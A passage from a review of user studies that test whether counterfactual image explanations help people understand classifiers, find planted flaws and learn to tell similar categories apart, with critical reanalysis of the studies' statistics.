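The preregistered user study used three trained Pacman agents, none of them defective. One received the game's normal rewards, which are highest for eating ghosts that have turned blue. Another was rewarded only for eating power pills, and the third for every step it survived. Participants saw five typical frames from each agent with the move it chose, and named up to two objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. One group saw only this, while two others could also move a slider from each frame to a counterfactual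 version, made by the old generator for one group and the new generator for the other.

Participants averaged 0.8 out of three points without counterfactuals, 1.18 with the old generator's frames and 1.65 with the new generator's. Scores with the new generator were significantly higher than without counterfactuals (p = 0.001, r = 0.48) and than with the old generator (p = 0.038, r = 0.28). The new generator's average was still just over half of the points, and only about half of its frames (46% to 59%, depending on the agent) produced the intended move.

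The researchers recruited 30 people per group but excluded seven from the new generator's group, two from the old one's and none from the group without counterfactuals. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the counterfactuals, which could only apply to the groups that had them. If the seven had scored as low as the group without counterfactuals, the new generator's group would still have averaged about 1.45, so the main result probably doesn't depend on the exclusions.

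In another task, participants compared the agents in pairs and chose which should play for them, once to score more points and once to survive longer. Counterfactuals made no significant difference. The study had enough people to detect only a fairly large effect, but there is also good reason to expect little benefit. The agent rewarded for surviving lasted about 6,490 steps on average, nine times as long as the other two, yet it scored the fewest points. Someone who correctly sees that it avoids ghosts can still choose it for points, because people tend to assume that an agent that survives longer also scores more. Ben had the same trouble when he could not tell that the seabird classifier was faulty.

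*ACTER* (2024) also found that counterfactual explanations did not make non-experts better at diagnosing and correcting failures. Its participants saw car crashes in a simulated highway task, with explanations based on changing the agent's earlier actions. These counterfactuals changed a sequence of actions rather than a picture, so the result is only weak evidence about generated images, but it is a reason not to generalise from Space Invaders to every task with an agent.

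### Finding a flaw that nobody named

Zemni and colleagues' classifier predicts from a photograph taken from a car whether that car can turn right. They deliberately trained it with a flaw, so that another car on the left could also lead it to predict "can't turn right".

The generator represents a street scene as 40 "blobs", each with a position, a size and a style, and many of them correspond to a car or a stretch of road. To explain a decision, the method rebuilds the photograph from blobs, then adjusts their positions and styles until the classifier's decision flips, keeping the changes small. The result might show a car further away, a car with its brake lights off or a road without a yellow line.

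Forty volunteers familiar with deep learning took part online. All studied 16 photographs with the classifier's decisions, and half of the volunteers also saw a counterfactual image for each photograph. Everyone then predicted the classifier's decisions on 12 new photographs, without explanations. The classifier was right on half of the photographs in each phase, so someone with perfect driving judgment who assumed it was always right would have scored 50%. To reduce the influence of particular photographs, the researchers drew five different sets and assigned participants to them at random.

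In *OCTET*, the group with counterfactuals predicted 70% of the decisions correctly, compared with 52.5% in the control group (p = 0.0028). That is about two more correct answers per person, and the p-value implies a Cohen's d of roughly 1. Label leakage, which might explain the result of the X-ray study, can't explain this one.

After the predictions, participants explained their answer for one more photograph and wrote down any particular behaviour or "problem or unexpected behavior" they had noticed. The researchers counted everyone who used the word "left". In the counterfactual group, 13 of 20 people (65%) used it, compared with nobody in the control group. This difference is very unlikely to be chance, but with only 20 people, the true rate in the counterfactual group could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%.

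Zemni and colleagues published all of the answers behind the 65%. One participant asked whether the classifier had been trained on mirrored photographs with unchanged labels, a mistake that would produce this kind of flaw. But two of the 13 mentioned cars on the left only as an influence on the classifier and named something else as the problem. The word count therefore includes people who noticed the pattern without recognising it as a fault.

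This is the best evidence that counterfactual images can help people discover a flaw, because nobody told the participants to consider the left side of the road or gave them a list that included it. The task was easier than a real review in some respects. Half of the classifier's decisions were wrong, so an attentive participant could tell there was a problem before seeing any explanation. The last question also suggested that there might be one. Several people in the control group reported problems, such as trouble with yellow lines or with the direction of traffic, and some of these may be real. Nobody reviewed a sound classifier, so the study can't show how often counterfactual images would make people report a flaw that isn't there. Slight background changes had that effect on some people in Sixt and colleagues' study.

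The same kind of misleading change occurs in the driving images. Zemni and colleagues report that most unwanted differences between a photograph and its counterfactual arise when the method rebuilds the photograph from blobs, before it makes any edits to change the classifier's decision. In about 9% of cases, rebuilding alone changed the decision.

The control group also saw half as many pictures, because each counterfactual gave the other participants an additional street scene that they knew had received the opposite decision. Showing the control group sixteen real photographs with the opposite decision would have been a fairer comparison. Another useful control would have been a group shown uninformative explanations. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study of saliency maps with 1,150 participants, including a scenario about detecting bias, that used such a group to test whether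 any explanation makes people pay more attention. The uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting the classifier's decisions.

The flaw also suited the new method, because it concerned the position of cars and the method's generator moves objects such as cars. An earlier generator that Zemni and colleagues used as a comparison in their technical tests keeps objects in place and changes only their appearance, so it might not have revealed the flaw. Participants saw only the new method's images, and only one flaw.

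### What a warning changes

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured the effect of a warning. They did not test counterfactual images, but their design distinguishes more clearly than the studies above between confirming a flaw and discovering it. They trained classifiers on pictures in which a planted signal (a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) marked one category. They called a classifier faulty if adding the signal to other pictures made it assign more than 85% of them to that category, and sound if the figure was below 10% for every signal.

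In the user study, 200 people assessed classifiers of dog breeds. The researchers told one group that the classifier might rely on such signals and told the other group nothing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They saw one of three explanation types or only the classifier's predictions:

- SmoothGrad saliency maps.
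- TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept affects a class. The user has to supply the concept as a set of example pictures, such as pictures with a tag.
- Influence functions, which rank the training pictures by their effect on the classifier's result for a given picture.

| Median rating | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
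| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty classifier. People either missed its reliance on the planted signal or did not think that reliance was serious enough to advise against using the classifier. With a warning, only the TCAV group's median fell below the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations are ineffective when nobody knows which signal to look for.

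The paper's table supports the explanations slightly more than this conclusion does. Without a warning, people given any of the three explanations rated the faulty classifier 3, while people who saw only predictions rated it 4. People given SmoothGrad or TCAV also rated the faulty classifier a point lower than the sound one, so these explanations may have caused some doubt. People given influence functions gave both classifiers the same middling rating. People who got a warning but no explanation rated the faulty classifier higher than the sound one, so the warning alone did not help. The paper describes its participants as practitioners, but 99 of the 200 had little or no familiarity with machine learning.

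An unknown flaw is so hard to find partly because of how the methods work. Someone must think of testing tags before TCAV can show that a classifier relies on them. A saliency map can highlight a tag only if the picture contains one, so a reviewer who looks at ordinary pictures may see nothing unusual. Adebayo and colleagues found that when a picture did contain a tag, the maps often highlighted it even for a classifier that ignored it.

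Counterfactual images may reveal flaws that a reviewer hasn't thought of. If drawing a tag on a dog photograph is the easiest way to change the label, the reviewer sees a tag appear. The driving study fits this argument, because its participants noticed that cars on the left mattered without looking for them. But cars are common in street photographs, and a generator trained on few or no images of tags may be unable to draw one. A classifier's reliance on blur would be harder still to notice, even if the generator produced blur. Olson and colleagues list blurry images among the side effects of their own method, and a viewer who expects blur from the generator has no reason to blame the classifier.

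In some recent work, the explanation system looks for the bias instead of the viewer. *DEXTER* (2025) generates a written report on a classifier's biases. In its user study, 100 crowdworkers read four reports on classifiers trained with and without a gender bias, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each report reflected the presence or absence of bias. Including unbiased classifiers improves on studies that test only faulty ones. But the readers only had to confirm a written claim about gender bias, so their ratings do not show whether they would have noticed the bias unaided.

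## Learning to tell similar categories apart

A classifier that can tell 200 species of birds apart could also be used to teach people to do it. In *machine teaching*, learners study pictures together with a classifier's explanations and then sort new pictures without the explanations. Label leakage is not a concern because the test covers birds rather than the classifier, and the explanations are no longer shown. But a high score reveals little about what the learner knows about the classifier.

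Goyal and colleagues designed the procedure that later studies with marked regions adapted. A learner studies photographs of two similar bird species, sees marked regions where the birds differ, and then sorts unmarked photographs. *SCOUT*, and later Vandenhende and colleagues, hid everything outside the marked regions.

| | Goyal and colleagues | *SCOUT* | Vandenhende and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
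| Learners | 26 graduate students in machine learning | Number not given | 25 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| Species pairs | About six per learner | 1 | 155 |
| Training | 9 photographs | 10 pairs of photographs | 10 pairs of photographs |
| Explanation appears | After a wrong answer | With every pair | With every pair |
| Rest of the photograph | Visible | Darkened | Blurred |
| Test | 5 photographs | 20 questions | 10 questions |
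| Group without explanations | Yes | Yes, with whole photographs | No |

### Feedback after a mistake

Each session in Goyal and colleagues' study covered two species, labeled Alpha and Bravo. During training, learners saw an example photograph of each species next to the answer buttons. After a wrong answer, one group learned only that the answer was wrong. A second group also saw a GradCAM heatmap of the photograph. A third group saw the photograph next to one of the other species in a similar pose, with a region marked in each. Learners then classified five test photographs without the examples or any feedback. Sessions took 3 minutes and 52 seconds on average.

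Learners correctly sorted 78.77% of the test photographs after counterfactual feedback, 74.29% after GradCAM feedback and 71.09% after plain feedback. On a test of five photographs, counterfactual feedback led to less than 0.4 more correct answers per session than plain feedback.

Goyal and colleagues report 87% confidence in the advantage over plain feedback and 51% confidence in the advantage over GradCAM, or p-values of about 0.13 and 0.49. They conclude that the comparison with heatmaps needs further study.

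The confidence levels look low for the amount of data. With 26 students and an average of 6.2 sessions each, there were about 161 sessions and 806 test answers. The paper does not give the number of sessions for each kind of feedback, but an equal split would mean about 269 answers per group. Suppose that every answer came from a different person. The standard error of the difference between two groups, which is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce, is then

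√(2p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the average accuracy of the two groups and n is the number of answers in each. For counterfactual and plain feedback, p is 0.749 and n is 269, which gives 3.7 percentage points. The observed gap of 7.7 points is 2.06 times as large, so the p-value is 0.04 and the confidence is 96%. The same calculation for GradCAM gives 78%.

The benefit over plain feedback looks significant if every answer is treated as independent, but not in Goyal and colleagues' analysis, probably because answers from the same session were related. A student with a good eye for detail gets most of the five questions right, and all five are easy if the two species look very different. Further answers from the same session therefore add less information than answers from new people. A confidence of 87% implies a standard error of about 5.1 points, which about 145 independent answers per group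 would produce. The equivalent for the GradCAM comparison is about 85 answers per group. These figures are rough because an uneven split between the groups would also increase the standard error, and the paper does not name its statistical test.

Learners saw an explanation only after a mistake, which probably made any real benefit look smaller. A student who sorted seven of the nine training photographs correctly saw only two explanations, and one who made no mistakes received the same training as the group with plain feedback. But counterfactual feedback also included an additional labelled photograph of the other species, chosen to match the pose of the first, so some of the improvement may come from that photograph instead of the marked regions.

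Goyal and colleagues also tested nine people with no knowledge of machine learning, in five sessions each. They scored 72.4% with counterfactual feedback and 61.7% with plain feedback. This gap is larger than the students', but the 45 sessions produced only 225 answers. Even if the answers were independent and evenly split between the two kinds of feedback, the p-value would be about 0.09. With plain feedback, the students scored nine points higher than these laypeople. The students may have been more motivated, or some may have known the photographs, which come from a standard collection in their field.

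### Hiding the rest of the bird

*SCOUT* states that Goyal and colleagues' experiment showed counterfactual feedback to be "much more effective" than telling learners whether they were right, but the p-value of 0.13 does not support this. The paper also describes the experiment as a Mechanical Turk study, although most of the learners were graduate students.

Their criticism of its design is more useful. When the whole photograph is visible, a learner may notice a difference in the tail even though the marked region is on the beak, so a good score doesn't show that the marked regions helped. The researchers therefore darkened everything outside the regions and told learners not to be distracted by the dark parts.

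*SCOUT* finds these regions without swapping anything. For each spot in a photograph of species A, it combines three heatmaps:

d = a(A) × ā(B) × a(s).

The first, a(A), is high where the photograph contains evidence for species A. The second, ā(B), is high where it contains little evidence for species B. The third, a(s), is high in the areas that make the classifier confident. The product is high only where all three are high, for example on a patch of throat that only one of the species has. Repeating the calculation with the species reversed marks such areas in the photograph of the other bird. Because the method doesn't search over possible swaps, it can process more than 26 photographs a second. Goyal and colleagues' search takes about 50 seconds per photograph on the same network. The speed matters for a teaching program that has to respond while the learner waits.

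The experiment used two species, the hooded warbler and the Kentucky warbler, which vary a lot within each species and cannot be told apart by colour alone. Learners first tried to sort 20 photographs, and all of them answered "Don't know" every time. They then studied ten pairs of photographs with explanations and answered 20 questions with only two options. One comparison group saw randomly placed highlights without knowing they were random. Another saw the same kind of pairs without highlights.

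Learners shown *SCOUT* regions averaged 95%, compared with 77% for those shown whole photographs and 60% for those shown random highlights. The random-highlight result shows that seeing just any part of the two birds teaches people little. The comparison with whole photographs is more important, because they contained everything the *SCOUT* group saw. The *SCOUT* group's 18-point advantage suggests that directing learners' attention to the right place helps more than letting them look at the whole bird.

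The paper's account of the experiment doesn't give the number of learners, which affects how far to trust this result. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, a gap of 18 points would have a p-value of about 0.02 with five learners in each group, but about 0.09 with three. The paper also summarises the result as an improvement from chance level to 95%, but everyone answered "Don't know" at the start, so the experiment didn't measure how well the learners would have guessed.

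Results from a single pair of species are weak evidence for a general claim, however many people took part. The two warblers may differ in a small, distinctive area that is easy to mark and remember. A pair that differs in overall shape or posture might give the opposite result, because darkening most of the photograph would hide that difference.

### From one pair to 155

Vandenhende and colleagues repeated the *SCOUT* procedure with 155 pairs of species, pairing each species with the one that the classifier most often confused with it. They replaced the names with "class A" and "class B", because learners could tell from a name such as "Red Headed Woodpecker" what to look for. They compared regions from their own method, which favours swaps between matching body parts, with regions from Goyal and colleagues' method and from *SCOUT*. To keep the comparison fair, they used the same classifier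 and photographs for all three methods and did not let their own method choose from several distractor photographs, as it normally can.

| Method that marked the regions | Randomly chosen photographs | Photographs chosen for better part matching |
|---|---|---|
| Vandenhende and colleagues | 80.5% | 82.1% |
| Goyal and colleagues | 76.7% | 64.3% |
| *SCOUT* | 77.4% | 62.8% |

On randomly chosen photographs, the new method was ahead by three to four points. The paper reports neither a significance test nor the spread of the scores. If one person took the ten-question test for each pair with each method, there were 1,550 answers per method. Treating these as independent gives p-values of about 0.03 against *SCOUT* and 0.01 against Goyal and colleagues' method. If the answers were as correlated as they seem to have been in Goyal and colleagues' comparison with plain feedback, the p-values would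 rise to about 0.12 and 0.06. Only 25 raters covered at least 465 combinations of species pair and method, so each must have worked on many. The paper does not report whether anyone saw the same two species again with a different method, which would have let them use what they had learned the first time.

Learners shown *SCOUT*'s regions scored 95% on two warblers but averaged only 77.4% across 155 pairs. The raters, the size of the regions and how the background was hidden may all have differed, but much of the drop probably comes from the choice of species.

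The right-hand column needs more careful reading because Vandenhende and colleagues selected its photographs using the quantity their method is designed to improve. They chose cases in which their regions fell on the same body part in both birds more often than the competing regions did. They say they wanted to exaggerate the difference to test whether matching parts matter for learning, and the design is reasonable for that purpose. The competing methods scored 12 to 15 points lower on these photographs than on random ones, as the researchers had predicted.

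But the new method's score rose by only 1.6 points, so around nine-tenths of the increase in the gap comes from the drop in the other methods' scores. The gap of about 18 points therefore does not measure how much better the new method teaches. Selecting photographs on which *SCOUT* or the swap search matched parts unusually well would probably have reduced or reversed the gap. Someone choosing a method for a real course would have to use the results for random photographs.

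Blurring the background also makes mismatched regions a bigger problem for learners. A learner who can see only a wing on one bird and a head on the other has no shared part to compare, but with the whole birds visible, they could ignore the markings and compare the two heads. Mismatches are common. When limited to one distractor photograph, as in the teaching experiment, even the new method placed both regions on the same part in only 22% of swaps, compared with 8% for Goyal and colleagues' method. Vandenhende and colleagues note that this measure counts some correct matches as misses because it represents each body part by a single point.

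All the learners saw some kind of counterfactual explanation. Unlike *SCOUT*, this study had no group that learned from whole photographs, so it compares three ways of marking regions but does not test whether any of them works better than clear, labelled photographs. Some species pairs might be easier to learn from such photographs, and students outside an experiment would normally see the whole bird.

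A marked region also doesn't show the learner which feature to notice. A marked wing, for example, could differ in colour or pattern. Vandenhende and colleagues therefore developed a way to add a short description, such as "striped wing", by estimating which attribute of the marked part contributed most to the change of label. They checked the descriptions against a database of bird attributes. The top description matched a real difference between the two species 74.5% of the time with their own regions, 67.0% with Goyal and colleagues' and 46.7% with *SCOUT*'s. They did not test whether the descriptions help people learn.

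### Highlights on a single picture

Before these experiments, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, taught people with heatmaps that marked the important parts of one picture at a time. The heatmaps show why a butterfly is a Viceroy, for example, without comparing it to another species. They were made with class activation mapping, a predecessor of GradCAM.

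The researchers used three sets of pictures:

- photographs of five butterfly species, of which the Monarch, the Viceroy and the Queen look much alike;
- scans of the retina that were normal or showed one of two conditions, macular edema or subretinal fluid;
- handwritten examples of three Chinese characters.

Learners on Mechanical Turk guessed the category of 20 pictures. After each guess, they saw the correct label, either alone or with the heatmap, which alternated with the picture every half second. They then sorted 20 new pictures without feedback. Each learner got a random set of test pictures, so the results do not depend on a few unusually easy or difficult ones. About 40 people took part in each combination of pictures and teaching method.

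The study also varied how the teaching pictures were selected. Some learners saw random pictures, while others saw a sequence that an algorithm had chosen in advance. The algorithm treats a learner as someone who holds a rule, such as "orange wings with black veins mean Monarch", and who may switch to another rule after a mistake. The probability that the learner holds rule h after seeing the teaching pictures T is

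P(h | T) ∝ P(h) × ∏ P(yₜ | h, xₜ).

P(h) is the probability of the rule before the lesson. The product covers only the pictures xₜ whose correct label yₜ contradicts the rule. Each of them makes the rule less likely, most of all when the rule was confidently wrong. The algorithm selects, one at a time, the pictures that should reduce the learner's errors the most. Mac Aodha and colleagues' own version, EXPLAIN, also favors typical pictures and heatmaps that mark a clearly defined area.

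| Average test score | Random pictures, label only | Random pictures, heatmaps | Older algorithm, label only | EXPLAIN, heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 65.20% | 67.31% | 65.00% | 68.33% |
| Retinal scans | 51.05% | 62.58% | 64.63% | 72.38% |
| Chinese characters | 47.05% | 58.90% | 51.91% | 46.35% |

The two groups that saw random pictures give the clearest test of the heatmaps, because only their feedback differed. The heatmaps raised scores by about two points on the butterflies and by nearly 12 on both the scans and the characters. The paper's table gives no measure of spread. If scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, a gap of 12 points between groups of 40 would have a p-value of about 0.01, and a gap of two points could easily be due to chance.

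The selection of pictures sometimes mattered as much as the heatmaps. On the retinal scans, people who saw the older algorithm's sequence with only labels did slightly better than people who saw random pictures with heatmaps. On the Chinese characters, EXPLAIN did worse than random pictures without heatmaps. Everyone in the EXPLAIN group saw the same sequence. Its fourth picture was an unusual example of the character they had just seen, and most of them misidentified it. Mac Aodha and colleagues think this confused learners early on. They rebuilt the sequence using human judgments of how similar the characters looked, and set by hand how easy each heatmap was to interpret. The average score then rose to 65.44%, the highest for the characters.

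This failure matters for studies of counterfactual images, which usually show a small, fixed set of examples. One bad example can lower a whole group's average, and adding more learners who see the same examples will not correct it.

Heatmaps on single pictures brought gains of 2 to 12 points over labels alone, and Goyal and colleagues' counterfactual regions brought a gain of about 8. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but there is no sign in these results that highlighting what distinguishes a picture from another category teaches much more than highlighting parts of a single picture. The best direct evidence is still Goyal and colleagues' comparison with GradCAM, prompted by Mac Aodha and colleagues' study, but it is inconclusive. Neither *SCOUT*'s teaching experiment nor Vandenhende and colleagues' included a group that saw ordinary heatmaps.

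### Black holes and butterflies

More recent work replaces the marked regions with generated counterfactuals. In *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025) tested their images on two tasks: telling Monarch butterflies from Viceroys, and sorting simulated images of gas flowing around a black hole into two types, MAD and SANE, which differ in the role of the magnetic field. Chiquier and colleagues say that astronomers had no established description of how the two types of image differ. The labels are certain because they come from the simulations.

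Their images differ from the other counterfactuals in this report because no classifier guides their creation. The method uses CLIP, a network that summarises a picture as a list of numbers. It averages the summaries of all the Monarchs and all the Viceroys and calculates the difference between the averages, Δc. To turn a Monarch with summary c into a Viceroy, it calculates

ĉ = c + ωΔc,

where ω controls the strength of the change. A diffusion model then rebuilds the photograph from its own noise, which preserves the pose and background, while the new summary ĉ steers it towards a Viceroy. The researchers checked the results with a group of three classifiers and showed learners only the images that changed the classifiers' label. Such images would be poor evidence of how those classifiers work, but they suit a learner who wants to know how the butterflies differ.

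The experiment had three groups of ten students, who volunteered in exchange for baked goods and knew nothing about either subject. All of them studied for three minutes and then labelled 50 images. The first group studied only real images with their labels. The other two groups spent one minute on the real images and two on videos in which a real image gradually changed into its counterfactual. For one of these groups, the counterfactuals came from an existing image-editing method that had done best in the researchers' technical tests.

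| Study material | Black holes, average (standard deviation) | Butterflies, average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 78.6% (13.7) | 61.6% (22.8) |
| Real images and the existing method's videos | 77.2% (11.5) | 62.8% (16.8) |
| Real images and the new method's videos | 90.8% (4.8) | 87.8% (10.4) |

Compared with real images alone, the new videos improved scores by 12 points on the black holes (p = 0.016) and by 26 points on the butterflies (p = 0.004). The averages and standard deviations in the table reproduce these p-values if each learner, rather than each answer, counts as one observation. The effect sizes are very large (d of about 1.2 for black holes and 1.5 for butterflies), but with ten people in each group, the true values could plausibly be as low as 0.2 and 0.5. The paper does not say whether the researchers assigned people to the groups at random.

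The comparison with real images is fair because every group had the same amount of study time. The group that saw the existing method's videos is also valuable, because it shows that watching one picture change into another is not enough to help people learn. On the butterflies, that method changed the classifier's label every time, just as the new one did, but its images missed the black line across the Viceroy's wing, which people need to tell the butterflies apart. Learners who saw those images did no better than learners who saw only real photographs.

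Learners' butterfly scores also varied widely without such help. The average was 61.6% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so at least one of the ten learners must have scored below 50%. People can score below chance by noticing a real difference but matching it to the wrong name. With the new videos, nine out of ten learners scored above 80%.

The comparison with real images could still have been a stricter test of the generated ones. The real images were unpaired, so learners had to find the relevant difference among butterflies in different poses and lighting. Goyal and colleagues matched their two photographs by pose. Adding a group that studied pairs of real butterflies matched in this way would show whether people need generated images.

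The gain on the butterflies may also reflect the task more than the images. Entomologists already know that the black line identifies a Viceroy, and learners could have learned to look for it from a single sentence. The black holes are a better test of Chiquier and colleagues' goal of teaching differences that nobody has put into words. Their images suggest that SANE simulations have more uniform wisps of gas and a less prominent bright ring. The gain on the black holes was smaller, partly because people who saw only real images already scored nearly 79%.

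### What learners keep

None of these papers reports a test on a later day. Goyal and colleagues' whole session, including the test, took less than four minutes, and Chiquier and colleagues' learners studied for only three minutes before theirs. Learners saw no explanations during the test, so their scores do not depend on having highlights on the screen. But remembering a wing pattern for a few minutes is much easier than remembering it for a month, and a method that makes the difference between categories obvious could lead people to put less effort into memorising it.

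A short-term effect would be enough for some uses. In *A Machine Teaching Framework for Scalable Recognition*, Wang and Vasconcelos propose that experts label a small number of pictures, which are then used to teach online workers who label the rest. Those workers would need to remember what they learned only until the job was done. But a labelling job can involve thousands of pictures, and tests with 5 to 50 pictures do not show whether accuracy lasts that long.

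There is better evidence that learning carries over to new photographs of the same categories. Mac Aodha and colleagues and Vandenhende and colleagues both took their teaching and test pictures from separate parts of a collection, so learners could not succeed by remembering individual pictures. But pictures from one collection often share irrelevant features. For example, Chiquier and colleagues used pictures of two grasses, squirreltail, which grows in dry climates, and Canada wild rye, which grows in humid ones. When their method changed a picture of one grass into a picture of the other, it altered the background more than the plant. Someone who learned from those images might identify the grasses by their surroundings, do well on test photographs from the same collection, and fail in a botanical garden where both grow side by side. Testing learners on photographs from a different source,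 or with the background removed, would reveal this reliance on surroundings.

The tests were also easier than identification in the field. With two options, a learner who can recognise one species gets the other by elimination. A birdwatcher has to choose among dozens of species, and a feature that separates a Kentucky warbler from one other warbler may not separate it from a third. Mac Aodha and colleagues' butterfly task, with five options, came closest to field identification. Heatmaps helped least in that task, and many learners still confused the three similar species at the end.

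None of the experiments compared lessons based on a classifier with a field guide, which is how most people learn to identify birds and butterflies. Guides pair a typical picture with arrows or a sentence about the distinguishing mark. Vandenhende and colleagues' descriptions of parts and attributes are a step towards generating such sentences automatically. Adding a group that reads the equivalent lines from a guide would show whether the generated lessons are worth using for species that experts have already described.

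## Ratings, realism tests and the counterfactuals people draw

Many papers that introduce a new kind of counterfactual image evaluate it with people but, unlike the teaching experiments, don't ask them to sort new pictures on their own. Instead, participants name the feature that changes in a row of images, try to pick out the generated image among real ones, or rate how satisfying the explanation is. Poor results on these tasks can expose bad images, but good results don't require participants to know anything about the classifier.

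### Naming the feature that changes

*Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2020) turns one picture into a row of variations along which the classifier's probability moves gradually from its original answer to the opposite one. With a smile classifier, for example, the face smiles more and more. In the evaluation, participants identified the attribute that varied across the images. StylEx (Lang and colleagues, 2021) trains an image generator together with the classifier, then looks for single attributes that change the classifier's output. Participants in its evaluation identified the varying attribute or described it in words.

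A high score on this task shows that people can see the change and that different people see the same one. This rules out adversarial noise, which produces no change that people could name.

Sixt and colleagues object that recognising "smiling" shows little about what a participant has learned about the model. Anyone who knows what a smile is can name it without knowing that there is a classifier, and would name it even if the generator had not used the classifier and had learned only how smiling and serious faces differ. Mertes and colleagues' plain CycleGAN was such a generator. If it changed the lungs as visibly as the version trained with the classifier did, the two would have scored equally on a naming test, although the plain version changed the classifier's label far less often.

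A person can name a change correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In the Two4Two study, slight changes in the background misled some participants. They would have passed a test that asked them to name the change, while participants who saw no change, and so judged the background correctly, would have failed it.

Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, list Singla and colleagues' evaluation among several image studies with problems in design, analysis or statistical significance, but do not say which of these problems it has.

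### Picking the generated image out of three

Realism tests ask whether people can tell a generated image from a real one. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with specialists. They adapted Augustin and colleagues' diffusion method to photographs of the retina and to OCT scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. The classifier for the photographs looked for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The classifier for the scans recognised three other retinal conditions.

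In each trial, participants saw two real images and one counterfactual, all of the same class, and had to pick the counterfactual. Guessing would be correct 33.3% of the time. The images disappeared after 20 seconds. For the photographs, half of the 80 trials used counterfactuals from the new diffusion method and half used ones from an older method, which changes the photograph directly without a diffusion model.

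The paper's methods section lists seven ophthalmologists and four AI researchers who work on eye images. Its results cover only six ophthalmologists and the four researchers, which fits the 800 answers in the analysis. Three participants also co-wrote the paper. They may have known better what to look for, but they had a stake in the outcome.

| Generated images | Participants | Correct picks | Share recognised, if the rest were guesses |
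|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, diffusion method | All ten | 36.3% | 4% |
| Photographs, older method | Ophthalmologists | 90.4% | 86% |
| Photographs, older method | AI researchers | 80.6% | 71% |
| OCT scans changed to "healthy" | Ophthalmologists | 66.7% | 50% |

The last column assumes that people recognise some images for certain and guess at random among the three for the rest. The 95% confidence interval for the diffusion photographs is 31.7% to 41.1%, so participants might have recognised none of them or as many as one in nine. Ilanchezian and colleagues call these photographs indistinguishable from real ones, which is fair for viewing times of up to 20 seconds, but a doctor with more time might do better.

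Replacing each counterfactual with another real photograph would have brought the score to exactly chance, but those photographs would have explained nothing about the classifier. Realism is therefore weak evidence that an image is a good explanation. It does matter for other uses Ilanchezian and colleagues have in mind, such as training doctors or showing patients how their disease might progress.

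The scans that the doctors most easily spotted as generated may have been the most informative about the classifier. When the method turned a scan with advanced disease into a healthy one, it filled the cavities with normal-looking tissue but did not restore the normal thickness of the layers. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that the classifier might have learned to separate healthy from diseased scans by an easy feature such as texture, while ignoring thickness. If so, the wrong thickness would show what the classifier ignores, and a generator that corrected it would hide the classifier's flaw, as Bender and colleagues warned. But the diffusion model may simply be bad at changing thickness, and a realism score cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

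A second test checked whether the changes made medical sense. Five ophthalmologists, one of them an author, judged whether 20 real photographs and 20 counterfactuals showed diabetic retinopathy serious enough to refer the patient. They graded 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the counterfactuals correctly (p = 0.6). The confidence interval for the counterfactuals is wide, from about 64% to 88%. The researchers had also chosen only counterfactuals that more than five participants had mistaken for real photographs in the first test. Still, the result is more useful than the realism score, because it suggests that the counterfactuals changed the classifier's output by adding and removing signs that doctors recognise. The task did not teach the doctors anything about the classifier and was not meant to.

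### What satisfaction ratings track

Computing measures is even cheaper than recruiting participants. Researchers routinely report how few features a counterfactual changes or how close it stays to the original, and treat good values as a sign of a good explanation. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* tested whether such measures match people's judgments of the explanations. It used tabular data on mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, so the results may not carry over to images.

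Each participant rated 12 of 85 counterfactuals, and each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. The five questions asked whether the model's prediction was accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The answers rose and fell together, and a single underlying factor accounted for 74.1% of their variation. People seem to have answered all five questions from one general impression, so a paper that reports high scores on five such scales may have measured only one quality.

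Only one of the seven computed measures, the trust score, correlated significantly with the combined rating across all 85 explanations (r = 0.307, p = 0.004), accounting for about 9% of the variation in the ratings. The trust score compares the counterfactual's distance from real examples of its new class with its distance from examples of the nearest other class, so a high value means the counterfactual lies well inside its new class. It does not measure people's trust. For the other six measures, including the number of changed features and the distance from the original, r was between −0.1 and 0.1.

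It is unclear whether people rated explanations better or worse when the trust score was higher. The published scale runs from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper does not mention reversing it for the analysis. If the scores were not reversed, people gave worse ratings when the trust score was higher, and the paper's conclusion that participants preferred smaller changes in the mushroom data would also be backwards.

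The researchers also tried to predict the ratings from all 127 combinations of the seven measures. For explanations outside the training data, the predictions were on average worse than assigning every explanation the average rating. This is weak evidence that combinations are useless, because a statistical model can easily fit noise when there are only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset. Individual participants also agreed little with one another, which limits how well any measure could match their ratings. Still, the study shows that good values on these measures can't replace asking people for their ratings. Asking people how satisfied they are also can't replace testing what they know.

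### Where people and classifiers see the change

*V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) compared people's judgments with the classifier's and reports a gap between them. The method lists the objects in a photograph and in a photograph of the other class, then finds the additions, removals and replacements that turn the first list into the second with the least total change. Replacing an object counts as a larger change the further apart the two words are in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. A diffusion model then makes the edits one object at a time until the classifier changes its label.

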